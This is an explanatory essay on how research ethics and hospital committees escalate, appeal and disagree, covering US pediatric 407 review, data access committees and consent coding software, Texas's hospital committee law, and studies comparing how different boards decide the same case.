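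HHS guidance describes the way around this limit, known as 407 review after the section of the regulations that created it. The board must find that the study offers a reasonable opportunity to understand, prevent or alleviate a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare. It must also resolve every other objection to the protocol. The board or its institution can then refer the study to OHRP, which may send it back if one of the three ordinary categories might fit.

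If OHRP accepts the referral, it recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and ethics, along with advocates for children. Each expert writes a separate recommendation, which OHRP publishes under the expert's name. The public can also comment. The secretary of HHS or a delegate then decides whether the study fits an ordinary category. If it doesn't, they decide whether it addresses a serious problem, follows "sound ethical principles" (HHS has no formula for judging this) and properly seeks the agreement of children and parents.

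The FDA has a parallel process for products it regulates. HHS convenes panels only for research it conducts or supports. For privately funded studies, OHRP recommends that the institution assemble its own independent experts and invite comments from the local community.

### The dextroamphetamine study

In 2003, researchers at the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) proposed giving children aged 9 to 18 a single 10-milligram dose of dextroamphetamine, a stimulant, and then scanning their brains. They planned to enroll 14 healthy children, 14 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and 12 pairs of twins in which only one twin had the disorder. Each child could earn up to $570.

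The NIMH IRB (2003) discussed the study on October 28. Six members thought the risk to healthy children was more than minimal and four did not. Members then split 5–5 on whether to postpone the final vote, and the chair broke the tie in favor of waiting a week.

According to the *11/4/03 Final Minutes* (2003), one member argued at the next meeting that many healthy children were probably already taking similar drugs because they had been misdiagnosed with ADHD. Another pointed out that little was known about how a single dose affects healthy children. A more basic objection came from a member who thought that giving a child a controlled substance without a medical reason could not be justified. Better data might have helped with the first two points but not the third.

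A motion to classify the risk as minimal failed 5–7. The board then voted 10–0, with two abstentions, to seek federal review. If the same 12 people took part in both votes, at least three of the five who had called the risk minimal supported the referral. The referral kept the study under consideration for them without requiring the members who thought the risk too high to approve it.

The NIMH IRB asked for more corrections in January 2004. In the *Request to Forward NIMH Protocol to DHHS for Review*, dated March 5, 2004, the board's chair disclosed that the vote had been divided and gave both sides' reasons. Several members feared that a child might conclude that experimenting with stimulants was safe, while others compared taking the dose to playing a contact sport or drinking a lot of caffeine. The federal reviewers could therefore weigh the minority's argument as well as the board's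 decision.

On September 10, 2004, an FDA ethics subcommittee judged the risk to be slightly more than minimal and thought the study could go ahead with conditions, according to The Pink Sheet Daily's *Attention Deficit Study In Healthy Children Can Proceed Under Certain Conditions*. The subcommittee's parent committee agreed five days later, adding that researchers should not give participants stimulants before they enrolled. FDA's docket, *Subpart D IRB Referral* (2004), lists only two public comments, one from a health professional and one from a private individual.

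The FDA filed its commissioner's findings on January 28, 2005, 15 months after the board's first discussion. In *Ethical Issues in Pediatric Research*, the FDA bioethicist Goldkind (2005) told a meeting that December that the commissioner had let the study proceed, but the sponsoring agency eventually withdrew it.

The subcommittee had agreed with the board's majority about the level of risk. The outcome changed because the commissioner had a power the board lacked, so the approval did not show that the board had made a mistake. But if two of the seven members in the majority had switched sides on November 4, the board could have treated the risk as minimal and approved the study itself.

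### How often federal review leads to approval

*Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* (Levine, Genel and colleagues, 2011) counted 22 referrals between 1991 and 2010. HHS approved six and disapproved four, and the other 12 were withdrawn.

In four of the withdrawn cases, the IRB reconsidered and found that it could approve the study after all. In six, the investigator gave up, sometimes partly because of the time involved, and in two, a multi-site study dropped the site in question. Altogether, ten of the 22 referrals ended with either the government or the original board finding that the study could be approved.

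The government shortened the process in 2003. Seven of the 22 referrals date from 2005 or later, and three of those ended in approval. The median time from submission to an approval with conditions was 10.2 months, and final approval took about eight more months. The FDA lists only five referrals that reached a public meeting of its pediatric advisers, the most recent in May 2017.

Levine and colleagues reported on a conference that two endocrinology societies called because they thought the rules were impeding research. Participants worried that investigators avoid proposing studies that might need federal review. That is plausible given the delays, but the 22 referrals cannot show how many such studies investigators never proposed.

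A board may also threaten a referral and then change its mind. In a trial of oral insulin for children at high risk of type 1 diabetes, the coordinating center's IRB and 13 others had approved the protocol when another board objected. Its members thought either that the children had no "condition" because they were not yet ill, or that if they did have one, a glucose test would be dangerous for them.

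The local investigator appealed in writing to the same board, including a statement in which the federal institute funding the trial interpreted "condition" more broadly. The investigator also pointed out that a child weighing 35 kilograms would swallow 61 grams of glucose in the test, less than the 64 grams in a medium orange drink from McDonald's. The board dropped its plan for federal review and approved the study six months after the initial submission. The appeal probably succeeded because it addressed the meaning of "condition" and a question of fact. The comparison with a soft drink would have done little to persuade a member who opposed any research on healthy children.

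Referral can also stop a study that other boards have accepted. Relias Media's *Committee looking at 407 review process* describes a proposed trial of Dryvax, a smallpox vaccine, in children. Two IRBs found the risk acceptable, but a third, which had no authority over the other boards' sites, asked for federal review. The experts' opinions went online, and the public scrutiny led to the trial's cancellation.

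Sponsors can avoid escalation by dropping the site whose board raised the objection. The remaining boards can then continue as before unless HHS intervenes. OHRP can suspend enrollment at the other sites during a federal review. SACHRP, an HHS advisory committee, addressed the problem in *OHRP Procedures for a 407 Panel Process for Multi-Site Research*.

### National appeals

After an unfavourable opinion, a British applicant can submit a new application, which suits a researcher who accepts the criticism and can fix the study. An applicant who thinks the committee was wrong can instead appeal, and a second research ethics committee then reviews the application. The second committee has no special moral authority over the first, so if it approves the study, this may simply show that committees differ.

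Denmark allows appeals from its regional committees to a national committee. Under the law quoted in Region Syddanmark's *Complaints procedures*, the investigator and sponsor together, or any other party to the case, can appeal within 30 days. The national committee then reviews the case again and makes a new decision. Because it hears cases from every region, it can also settle questions on which the regional committees disagree.

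The national committee makes the first decision on some especially complex research. A ministry can hear complaints about those decisions, but only on legal points. A researcher can therefore complain that the committee misread the law, but not that it gave too much weight to a small risk.

Canada's national research ethics policy requires institutions to provide an appeal. The researcher must first ask the original board to reconsider. If it still refuses, an appeal committee can approve the study, reject it or require changes, and its decision is final. Members of the original board cannot sit on the appeal committee, but the two groups may still share an employer, which makes the appeal less independent than Denmark's.

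Few published figures exist on how often these appeals succeed, and a success rate would be hard to interpret because researchers choose which refusals to contest. Many would rather change a consent form than spend months defending it. A high rate could mean that committees often make mistakes, or that only researchers with strong cases appeal.

### Courts and the Texas law

*Hospital Ethics Committees*, from Saint Joseph's University, describes the usual order for handling hospital disputes: a consultant investigates, the committee makes a recommendation, the doctor and family discuss it, and if they still disagree, a court decides. The judge does not have to accept the committee's reasoning.

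Committee review sometimes replaces outside scrutiny. Pope reports that nursing homes in New Jersey had to tell a state ombudsperson about decisions to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment from elderly residents who could not decide for themselves, unless an approved ethics committee had reviewed the decision. Israel makes its committees more like courts by requiring the chair to be qualified to serve as a district court judge.

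Texas law lets a hospital stop treatment over a family's objection once the hospital's committee has sided with the doctor, and it protects doctors who follow the procedure from liability. The family can ask a judge for more time, but must show that another provider is reasonably likely to take the patient. The law does not require the judge to decide whether the committee was right.

In 2023 Texas lengthened the waiting period from 10 to 25 days and the notice families receive before the committee meets from 48 hours to seven days. It also limited the procedure to patients who cannot make their own decisions and required hospitals to report its use to the state. The changes give families more time to find another hospital or a lawyer, but the committee still has the same power at the end of the process.

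The best-known dispute began before the revision. In October 2019 a committee at a Fort Worth children's hospital agreed that doctors could stop treating Tinslee Lewis, a baby with severe heart and lung disease. Her mother sued, and court orders kept the treatment going while the case continued. Tinslee went home in April 2022. Under the old timetable she would probably have died in November 2019, but her survival does not settle whether the treatment was worth the suffering the doctors described. One case also cannot show how often committees misjudge a patient's prospects.

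### Who can escalate, and in which direction

A second decision can change a study's chance of approval even if nobody judges any better than before. Suppose half of all committees would approve a borderline study, so its chance of approval by one committee is 50 percent. If the researcher can appeal a refusal to another committee that decides independently, the chance rises to 75 percent. If the second committee can instead veto approvals, and is as likely to refuse the study as approve it, the chance falls to 25 percent. Real appeal bodies usually know the first decision, so the effect would be smaller but in the same direction.

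Under the American rule, institutional officials can only add protection for subjects. This makes sense where senior officials have a stake in approval, but it gives no one above the board the power to correct a mistaken refusal. Federal pediatric review can remove a protection, so its safeguards include outside experts, public comment and a decision-maker who does not work for the institution. In a hospital, it may be unclear which outcome is protective, since the family may see continued treatment as a rescue and the doctors as a harm.

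Who can escalate matters just as much. If only applicants can appeal, a higher body will hear about refusals that researchers think are too strict, but seldom about approvals that were too lenient. The people who would bear the risk can't correct this, because researchers haven't recruited them yet. Dissenting board members know the case and could speak up for them.

Outvoted members have little recourse under American rules. If the NIMH board had voted 7–5 that the risk was minimal, the five could not have required a federal review. They could have asked the institute's officials to block the study, but the officials would have been free to ignore them.

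A board could let a third of its members refer an approval to a higher body. On a 12-member board, that would take four people, so one persistent objector could not hold up every study. The higher body would still need a deadline, because a ten-month review can end a study just as a refusal would. The rules should also say what happens to the study during the review. A study of healthy volunteers can usually wait, but a patient on a ventilator needs treatment to continue until the higher body decides.

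## Written criteria in data access committees

Data access committees (DACs) try to prevent many disputes by judging requests against terms written in advance, often in the consent forms that donors signed. Members can then ask whether a request fits those terms instead of whether they like the research.

A data access committee can easily decide on a request when a cancer researcher wants data from people who agreed to cancer research. The decision is harder when a request fits the terms people agreed to but some members still believe the study would hurt them.

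### How a committee reviews a request

An applicant fills in a form that describes the study and lists the datasets it needs. Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators*, asked the committee members they interviewed for copies of these forms, which ran from 3 to 18 pages. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*, describe three things that committees check:

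1. The proposed use is one that the donors' consent permits.
2. The researcher is qualified and allowed to have the data.
3. The project has the ethics and regulatory approvals it needs.

For dbGaP, a database of genetic studies at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the applicant's own institution must approve the request before the NIH committee decides, according to NIH's *Starting Point to Applying for dbGaP Data*.

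The check on consent is difficult because consent forms vary in wording and are sometimes ambiguous. Lawson, Cabili and colleagues (2021), in *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets*, report that some committees read a ban on "commercial use" as excluding companies, while others read it as excluding commercial purposes, whoever pursues them. A university team that wants to develop a blood test and sell the rights to a manufacturer could get the data under the first reading but not the second, even if both committees hold the same view of commerce.

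### Turning consent into codes

One remedy is to translate consent forms into standard terms. Dyke and colleagues proposed 19 codes for this in 2016, but *Getting your DUCs in a row* (2024) points out that users could not vary, elaborate or reverse a code's meaning. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), a nonprofit that develops standards for sharing genetic data, built on the codes and in 2019 approved the Data Use Ontology (DUO), a list of defined terms arranged so that software can identify which terms include others. *Aligning NIH’s existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard* (Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues, 2023) counts five permissions in the ontology, which mostly name a kind of research, and 13 modifiers, which add limits.

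In an invented example, 4,000 people give blood to a university for health research by nonprofit organizations. The university labels the data "health, medical or biomedical research" and "not-for-profit use only." Another university then asks to use the data to look for genes that raise the risk of melanoma, a skin cancer. The check runs as follows:

1. The applicant labels the request "disease-specific research," adds the standard term for melanoma and states that the work is not for profit.
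2. The software finds that disease-specific research is a kind of health research, so the donors' permission covers it.
3. The software compares the modifiers and finds that the applicant meets the only limit.
4. The software suggests approval, and the committee checks the applicant's identity and the study's other approvals.

The same study would get different answers for other datasets, and a drug company that proposed it for profit would sometimes get a different answer than the university would.

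| What the donors agreed to | University's melanoma study | Drug company's melanoma study |
|---|---|---|
| General research | Fits | Fits |
| Health research, not for profit | Fits | Does not fit |
| Cancer research | Fits | Fits |
| Diabetes research | Does not fit | Does not fit |

A committee member who distrusts drug companies might want to refuse all their requests. If the committee decides only whether a request fits the terms of the consent form, that distrust is no reason to refuse a company cancer data when the form did not exclude companies. The members therefore do not have to settle their differences about the drug industry.

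Older consent forms are harder to code. Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues manually compared 3,575 use limits in dbGaP with the ontology, and experts, mostly chairs of NIH committees, decided the doubtful cases. The ontology could express 93 percent of the limits fully and another 3 percent in part. Of the 112 that did not fit, 41 named an area of research, such as aging or smoking, and 40 named a loose group of disorders.

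A label that only partly fits the consent wording can misrepresent what donors agreed to. The disease vocabulary has a term for brain disease but none for brain health. If someone coded "brain health and disease" as "brain disease," the label would exclude a study of memory in healthy people that the original wording allowed.

### Comparing software with committees

The Broad Institute, a research center affiliated with Harvard and MIT, developed the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS), which does this kind of matching and suggests a decision to the committee. In a comparison that Rahimzadeh and colleagues described in 2022, the software's suggestions were the same as the human committee's decisions on all 51 requests. Two of the four researchers worked at the Broad.

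This is good evidence that software can do the matching, although 51 requests are too few to rule out occasional errors. If the software and the committee disagreed on 5 percent of all requests, they would still agree on all 51 about 7 percent of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that a decision is right, because a committee that never considers stigma could agree every time with software that can't take it into account.

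Data access committee members are cautious about letting software decide requests. Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, surveyed 35 members from around the world between March and June 2022. Ten were interested in software that would approve or reject requests for general-research data without human review. Five wanted this for disease-specific research and four for ancestry research, while eight had no interest at all.

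For the 2024 interview study, Rahimzadeh and colleagues spoke to 17 committee members in 13 interviews, all of whom rejected full automation. The members welcomed automated help with tedious work such as spotting missing documents, but wanted people to judge privacy protections, harm to groups and the purpose of a study. One said that some of what arrives with a request doesn't "neatly fit into check boxes."

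The survey and interview results are compatible, since a person can accept automatic decisions on simple requests and oppose them for everything else. But many interviewees worked at large, well-funded institutions, and people may be reluctant to say that software could replace them.

Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues plan to automate decisions gradually, starting with the datasets that have the fewest restrictions. Matching is simplest for these datasets, but they also have the fewest terms that could exclude a harmful study. If no person reads the requests, a study that might stigmatize a group is most likely to be approved where the donors' permission is broadest.

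### A request that fits the terms and still divides members

Suppose a third university asks for the data from the same 4,000 people. Its researchers want to know whether a gene linked to alcohol dependence is more common in a small ethnic minority than among the other donors. This is health research and the university is a nonprofit, so the software suggests approval.

Three of the five committee members agree. They point out that many people in the minority die from drinking and that the study could lead to better treatment. The other two expect headlines about a people who are "born to drink." Those headlines would also harm members of the minority who never gave blood or consented.

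Cheah and Piasecki require minimal risk to groups as well as to individuals. They also say that a committee should mainly ask whether the likely public benefit outweighs the likely harm. These tests can lead to opposite decisions about the alcohol study, because a large benefit may outweigh a harm that is more than minimal. A committee that adopted both would have to decide which takes priority, and its members could still disagree about what counts as minimal.

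The British committee METADAC had criteria that covered the two members' objection. It controlled access to genetic data and samples from five studies that follow people over many years. *Better governance, better access* (Murtagh, Blell and colleagues, 2018) lists eight criteria. Some are close to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicants are genuine researchers. Others require a prediction, such as whether there is a significant risk that the research will upset, alienate or harm participants, or harm the study.

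Under METADAC's criteria, the two members could argue for refusal without claiming that the request violates the donors' consent. The committee would still have to decide whether the risk of hostile headlines is significant, because the criteria do not determine this.

A more specific rule can leave members less to decide. One of METADAC's studies, which follows people born in 1958, bars research on the genetics of intelligence, sexuality and criminality. This clearly rules out a request to look for genes linked to burglary, but it is less clear whether it rules out looking for genes linked to leaving school early, which a member might see as research on intelligence.

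METADAC also gave two seats to people who had taken part in similar studies, though not the ones it governed. Members of an earlier British committee had often discussed what participants might think, with no participants present. Murtagh and colleagues, several of whom ran METADAC or served on it, say that these two members' unease led to closer scrutiny and sometimes to different decisions. They give no example of a changed decision, so it is hard to tell how much the two seats mattered. Both members were also social science researchers and may not have reacted as other participants would.

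### How divided committees decide

DACs have no common voting rule. In the 2022 survey by Lawson and colleagues, 32 people answered a question about how their committee makes decisions. Thirteen said it decides by majority vote, 13 said it requires unanimity, five said the chair decides, and one said individual members do.

The alcohol study would pass by three votes to two under majority rule. Under unanimity, it would fail unless both objectors changed their votes. If the chair decided, it could pass or fail.

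The outcome also depends on which members review the request, and about half of the respondents said that only some of their committee's members do. If the five-member committee picked three reviewers at random, both objectors would be among them in 3 of the 10 possible combinations. A majority vote of the reviewers would then refuse the study, although most of the full committee supports it. If approval had to be unanimous, the reviewers would refuse the study in 9 of the 10 combinations.

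According to *The governance structure for data access in the DIRECT consortium*, a small executive group in this medical research partnership approved straightforward requests and referred the rest to the full committee and, if necessary, to the management board. Some members of the executive group had also helped write the data policy, so they could notice when a request exposed a gap in it. This arrangement works only if the executive group recognizes difficult requests, and the alcohol study would look straightforward to anyone who checked only the consent terms.

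There is little evidence on how often DAC members disagree about values. In the survey, 71 percent of respondents named incomplete requests as a common cause of delay, and 29 percent named members' different readings of the data terms. The 29 percent figure mostly concerns disagreements about what words mean, and Lawson and colleagues report no figure for disputes about values.

The GAIN committee's record has the same gap. From 2007 the committee controlled access to data from six genetic studies, including research on mental illness and diabetes. *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data* reports that it approved 749 of the 945 requests it received through 2011, and that the median time to approval fell from 14 days to 8. The other 196 requests did not necessarily cause disagreement, since a committee can agree unanimously that a request is incomplete or breaks the terms. A 2007 presentation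 by NHGRI, the US genome research institute, lists eight regular members, all from NIH. They may have disagreed less than a committee that included patients would have.

### Appeals and published reasons

An applicant who is refused access may have no independent body to appeal to. Cheah and Piasecki would leave the final decision with the institution that holds the data, mainly because they think it will then share more willingly. But a researcher who suspects the institution of protecting its own scientists would have to appeal to that same institution.

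METADAC heard appeals for TwinsUK, a study whose data it did not otherwise govern, so applicants could take their case to people outside the study. Cheah and Piasecki object that it is unclear whom independent committees answer to. An outside appeal body could partly answer this objection by publishing the reasons for its decisions.

Most decisions by data access committees are not public, according to Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues. METADAC required a plain-language summary of each project and published the summaries on its website. Poor descriptions of the research were the main reason METADAC asked applicants to revise their requests. Donors can learn from a summary what researchers are doing with their data, but not why the committee thought the risk of stigma was acceptable.

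Software could help with the simpler cases by recording each request and decision. A company could then see that the committee refused its melanoma study because the donors had limited their data to nonprofit use, and could challenge that reading of the consent form. For the alcohol study, the software would record only that the request fit the terms, so the committee would have to write down the rest of its reasoning.

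### Who writes the criteria

Critics can object that fixed criteria only move value judgments to whoever wrote the criteria. The 1958 study's ban on certain genetic research is an example. The consent material did not mention the ban, but nurses heard about it when they trained to take the samples, and an earlier committee decided that the nurses might have told some participants. Later committees kept the ban out of respect for those people. The ban also binds participants who never heard of it, and who might have welcomed the research.

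Several groups make such choices before a request reaches a DAC. Research teams write the consent forms. For dbGaP, the institution that submits the data chooses the limits in consultation with its IRB.

The people who maintain the Data Use Ontology decide which limits on data use have a standard term. Anyone can propose a term, and the public has two weeks to comment on approved changes. But each proposal needs a practical use that promotes data sharing, and a patient group that wants a term to restrict research may find that hard to show.

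Some people with rare diseases worried that such a short list could not represent their conditions. In their 2021 paper on the ontology, Lawson and colleagues called this a "red herring," because broader terms would also permit research on those diseases. This addresses the concern of patients who want more research, but not of those who want to limit their data to one disease, since a broad label also permits research on the other diseases it covers. Representatives of RARE-X, a rare disease organization, still became strong supporters of the ontology.

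As the objection says, written criteria move the value judgments to the drafting of the terms, but this has advantages. Donors can read the terms before they agree to them. The people who write the terms usually don't know who will apply, so they can't easily favor a friend or block a rival. A committee that judges each request afresh also makes value judgments, but applicants learn of them only when the decision arrives.

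Fixed criteria are weakest when research changes. METADAC was created partly because an earlier committee was not equipped to handle new kinds of genetic data. Consistency does not help then, because software that applies an outdated term makes the same mistake on every request.

Data holders who share a central committee have to decide who writes its criteria. In *Anonymization, accountability, and access* (2026), one interviewee describes holders letting such a committee decide "within certain guardrails" without asking them each time. Another asks whether those with larger datasets should have more say in how access works. If they do, a large hospital could set the limits for a small patient registry whose donors have more to fear from stigma.

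A committee can also write new criteria after a difficult case. The members who argued over the alcohol study might agree that any comparison between ethnic groups needs a publication plan worked out with people from those groups. The next applicant would then know the requirement before designing the study. The committee should record the three-to-two split and each side's reasons next to the new rule, and set a date to review it.

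## How far boards differ on the same case

A rule that one committee writes after a difficult case does not bind other committees, which may decide the same case the other way. Researchers have measured how often this happens by sending the same study to several boards. In the most realistic of these tests, three of 12 British committees refused a trial that the other nine approved.

### One trial before 12 committees

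Doctors disagree about whether premature babies should have milk during a blood transfusion. Some fear that it raises the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a gut disease that affects about one in 20 very premature babies and kills about a third of those who get it. Others think stopping feeds is more dangerous. British hospitals do both, and the WHEAT trial would assign about 4,500 babies at random to one practice or the other.

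For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi sent the same application, for the neonatal trial WHEAT, to 12 British research ethics committees with the help of the Health Research Authority. The committees had agreed to take part in a test of this kind, but their members did not know which application it was. Four staff coordinators noticed the duplicate and were told about the test in confidence.

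Opt-out consent was the most disputed part of the application. Staff would explain the trial to parents, usually within a day of the baby's admission, and enroll the baby unless the parents objected. The researchers pointed out that doctors do not currently ask parents for consent to either feeding practice. They also argued that opt-in trials tend to recruit healthier patients, which makes the results less useful for everyone else.

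Nine committees approved the trial, and three refused it because of the opt-out. One of the three called the opt-out "recruitment without consent" and refused without asking for a written reply. Another said the researchers should ask parents for consent because they had an opportunity to do so. The third accepted that an opt-out could be justified in some studies but not in this one, and worried that parents would take it as a sign that the trial carried no risk.

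Neither poor communication nor inexperience with research on children explains the refusals. The researchers had spoken to all three committees that refused, either in person or by phone. Six of the 12 committees were designated for research on children, and one of those six refused, compared with two of the other six.

A fourth committee first raised much the same objection, writing that the opt-out "does not seem to be ethical" because it subtly pushed parents towards taking part. It approved the trial after the researchers sent more evidence supporting the method. Other committees asked for safeguards, such as a card telling parents how to withdraw. Most of the committees also objected to a sentence suggesting that babies outside the trial might face more risk, but they accepted milder wording.

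### The chance that two committees disagree

One way to measure a split is by the chance that two committees picked at random would disagree. Twelve committees make 66 possible pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2). With nine approvals and three refusals, the committees disagree in 27 of those pairs (9 × 3), so the chance is 41 percent. Even a 6–6 split would have made it only 55 percent.

The figure is precise for these 12 committees but not for British committees in general. If the 12 were a random sample, the share of all committees that would refuse the trial could plausibly be from about 5 to 57 percent, and the chance that two committees disagree could be as low as 10 percent or as high as 50. But they were not a random sample, because only 27 of the 88 committees the HRA invited agreed to take part. WHEAT compared two treatments already in common use, and committees might agree more often or less often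 about a new drug.

### Two exercises that the committees knew about

The HRA also runs its own comparisons, called Shared Ethical Debates. For each one, it sends about 20 committees a real application that has already been decided, and they review it at a meeting and return their minutes. Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analyzed two of these exercises in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*.

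Fifteen committees reviewed the same proposed study, which would test Chinese herbal medicine against a placebo in people with recurrent urinary tract infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavourable one. It was not clear from the minutes why some committees refused the study while others with similar concerns asked for changes.

The other study concerned a "safer sleep box" for newborns who share a bed with their parents. Fifteen of 20 committees gave a provisional opinion and five gave an unfavourable one. Those that refused were worried about safety or including vulnerable mothers. Some committees saw the young mothers' involvement as a problem, while others thought it was necessary for the research.

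| Case | Decisions | Pairs that differ | Chance that two committees differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHEAT | 9 approved, 3 refused | 27 of 66 | 41% |
| Herbal medicine | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 54 of 105 | 51% |
| Sleep box | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 75 of 190 | 39% |

The herbal medicine committees were almost as divided as 15 committees can be, since an 8–7 split would give 53 percent. But these two exercises recorded the committees' first reactions, whereas the WHEAT figure is for final decisions. The committees in the exercises could not question the researchers, and a provisional opinion usually becomes an approval once the researchers reply. If researchers had been present, some of the refusals might have been provisional opinions instead.

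The committees also knew they were taking part in an exercise. Trace and Kolstoe suspect that this made some try too hard, while others had surprisingly little to say and may have wanted to get on to their real applications.

### Agreement on the decision, disagreement on the reasons

Committees that reach the same decision can still make very different demands. The 15 committees that reviewed the herbal medicine study made 315 comments, which Trace and Kolstoe grouped into 130 themes. Only eight themes came up in more than half of the committees. Fourteen of the 15 commented on the study's objectives and outcomes, and 10 asked how the researchers would detect side effects or a worsening infection. Most of the remaining themes were administrative, and 37 concerned the information sheet for participants.

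A researcher who received a provisional opinion from one of these committees would therefore have had to make a set of changes that most of the others would not have requested. This is mainly a nuisance when the request is for a clearer sentence, but it matters more when one committee notices a danger that the rest have missed.

Trace and Kolstoe propose scoring each committee by dividing the number of widely shared themes it raised by the total number of themes it raised. A committee that raised only widely shared themes would score 1. The average scores were 0.23 for the herbal medicine study, 0.35 for the sleep box and 0.32 for WHEAT. Only one committee in the three exercises scored above 0.5.

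Committees can score higher by raising fewer themes. On the herbal medicine study, one committee raised nine themes, four of them widely shared, and scored 0.44. Another raised 35 themes, five of them widely shared, and scored 0.14, even though it had noticed more of the common problems. A committee would also lose points for being the only one to spot a fatal drug interaction. An administrator could use the score to decide whose minutes to read, but a low score does not necessarily mean poor work.

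Trace and Kolstoe report that earlier comparisons also found committees more consistent in their decisions than in their reasons. A 2007 review by Edwards and colleagues covered 26 articles, and in five of them some committees approved a study that others rejected.

### American boards and low-risk studies

American researchers have had less need to stage such tests, because until recently each hospital in a large study usually sent the protocol to its own board. Between 2002 and 2004, Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) ran an observational study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs primary care clinics. They designed the study to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites agreed that it did, and 31 sent it to a full board. One site exempted it from review, although it did not qualify for exemption, and one rejected it as too risky.

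Two sites picked at random would have differed on whether the study could go ahead only about 5 percent of the time (42 of 903 pairs). They would have differed on what kind of review it needed 44 percent of the time, counting the rejection as a separate category. Calling boards "inconsistent" therefore means little without specifying what they differed on.

The reviews took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. The slowest site took 798 days to approve the study, and the fastest took 52. Three-quarters of the sites required at least one resubmission, usually for changes to the consent form's wording, and only 12 percent required a change of substance or procedure. Twelve sites asked for provisions that would have directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

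Two smaller studies had similar trouble. *Variation in local institutional review board evaluations of a multicenter patient safety study* describes a project in which researchers watched heart operations and interviewed staff at five hospitals. One board exempted the project from review, while another required a full committee review and verbal consent from patients and staff. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* describes a study in which nine sites exchanged more than 15,000 pages without substantially changing the study's essential procedures.

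All three studies were low-risk, so they show how much effort boards can put into differences that barely affect participants, but not how often boards disagree about a dangerous drug.

### How board chairs judge risks to children

An American board cannot approve research on children until it has classified the risk. Shah, Whittle and colleagues (2004), in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*, phoned 188 IRB chairs in 2002 and asked them to classify procedures performed on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research. The table gives some of their answers. Its rows do not add up to 100 percent because some chairs said they didn't know.

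| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase over minimal | More than a minor increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey on sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

Among the chairs who gave an answer, two picked at random would have disagreed half the time about whether the MRI scan was minimal risk. Even for the blood draw, they would have disagreed 30 percent of the time. Whether a procedure is classed as minimal risk often decides whether healthy children can take part.

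Some of the answers were hard to defend. Shah and colleagues note that an allergy skin test is a routine examination, which should make it minimal risk under the federal definition, yet 70 percent of chairs rated its risk higher. They also estimate that a car trip across town at rush hour carries about the same risk of death as the drug study, which most chairs considered too dangerous to approve without a direct benefit to the child. Contrary to federal guidance, 10 percent of chairs counted payment as a direct benefit.

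The chairs answered alone, by phone, and without the definition in front of them. A full board might have corrected some of the mistakes, so the survey is probably a better measure of the disagreement members bring to a meeting than of the disagreement among boards' decisions.

### Hospital committees and consultants

Hospital ethics committees differ too, though the evidence is more limited. For *What is happening during case deliberations in clinical ethics committees?*, Pedersen, Akre and Førde (2009) watched nine Norwegian committees discuss the same written case. The committees reached different conclusions, which seemed to depend on members' interpretations, experience and knowledge. Some neglected important parts of the case. Discussions tended to be more systematic when the committee followed a set procedure and wrote on a blackboard.

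An American survey had found a similar spread among individual advisers. Fox, Daskal and Stocking (2007) followed it up in *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state*. The original survey gave seven versions of a case to people at a meeting of ethics consultants, most of whom served on ethics committees. They generally agreed on only one version, in which the patient's written directive and the family both favored stopping treatment. In that version, 93 percent recommended stopping all treatment. Recommendations varied considerably when the directive and the family's wishes were less clearly aligned. No respondent followed the directive in every version, and respondents' own preferences about treatment influenced their advice.

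A family that disagrees with a patient's directive might get different advice from different consultants. Differences between committees matter most in Texas, where a committee's view can determine whether treatment continues.

### Why boards differ

Boards sometimes differ because one has facts that another lacks. Shah and colleagues think a shortage of data on how children experience procedures, such as the anxiety an allergy test causes, may explain some of the chairs' disagreement. Better data would help there, but would not have resolved the objection of the WHEAT committee that considered an opt-out to be no consent at all.

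Other differences come from vague or misread rules. The regulations describe minimal risk but give no standard for a "minor increase" over it. Committees in the herbal medicine exercise interpreted the word "storage" in Britain's Human Tissue Act differently, so they disagreed about whether the law covered the material the researchers would collect. Clearer guidance could settle disagreements of this kind.

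Guidance may not reduce disagreement. Chairs who said they relied on the federal definition of minimal risk were more likely than others to consider several procedures risky, including a blood draw. Older chairs tended to see less risk in several procedures, such as a spinal tap under sedation. Members' backgrounds, the chair's style and local precedents can affect how a board applies the same wording.

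Boards can also have good local reasons to differ. A treatment that is standard at one hospital may be unusual at another, so joining a trial of it changes the patient's care more at the second. State laws may also differ. Local differences can't explain the WHEAT split, because all 12 committees reviewed the same national trial.

Chance alone could explain a split of that size. Suppose 60 percent of all potential board members would approve a trial and the rest would refuse it. If each board has nine members drawn at random from this pool and decides by majority, about 73 percent of boards will approve the trial, and two boards will reach different decisions 39 percent of the time. Each board is a small sample of the pool, so disagreement among individual members leads to different decisions across boards.

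The same board might also decide differently on another day, with two members absent or a different primary reviewer. No comparison here tested a committee twice on the same case, so they can't separate lasting differences between committees from this kind of chance variation. The committee that wrote that opt-out consent "is not a concept the Committee recognises" seems likely to have given the same answer a month later, but the one that changed its mind after reading more evidence might not have.

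### Whether inconsistency is a fault

Gale and colleagues think inconsistency between boards serves patients and researchers poorly and risks a breakdown in trust. Researchers waste time when one committee demands what another would have refused. Inconsistency may also be unfair to participants, since people in one town may face a risk that a board elsewhere considered unacceptable.

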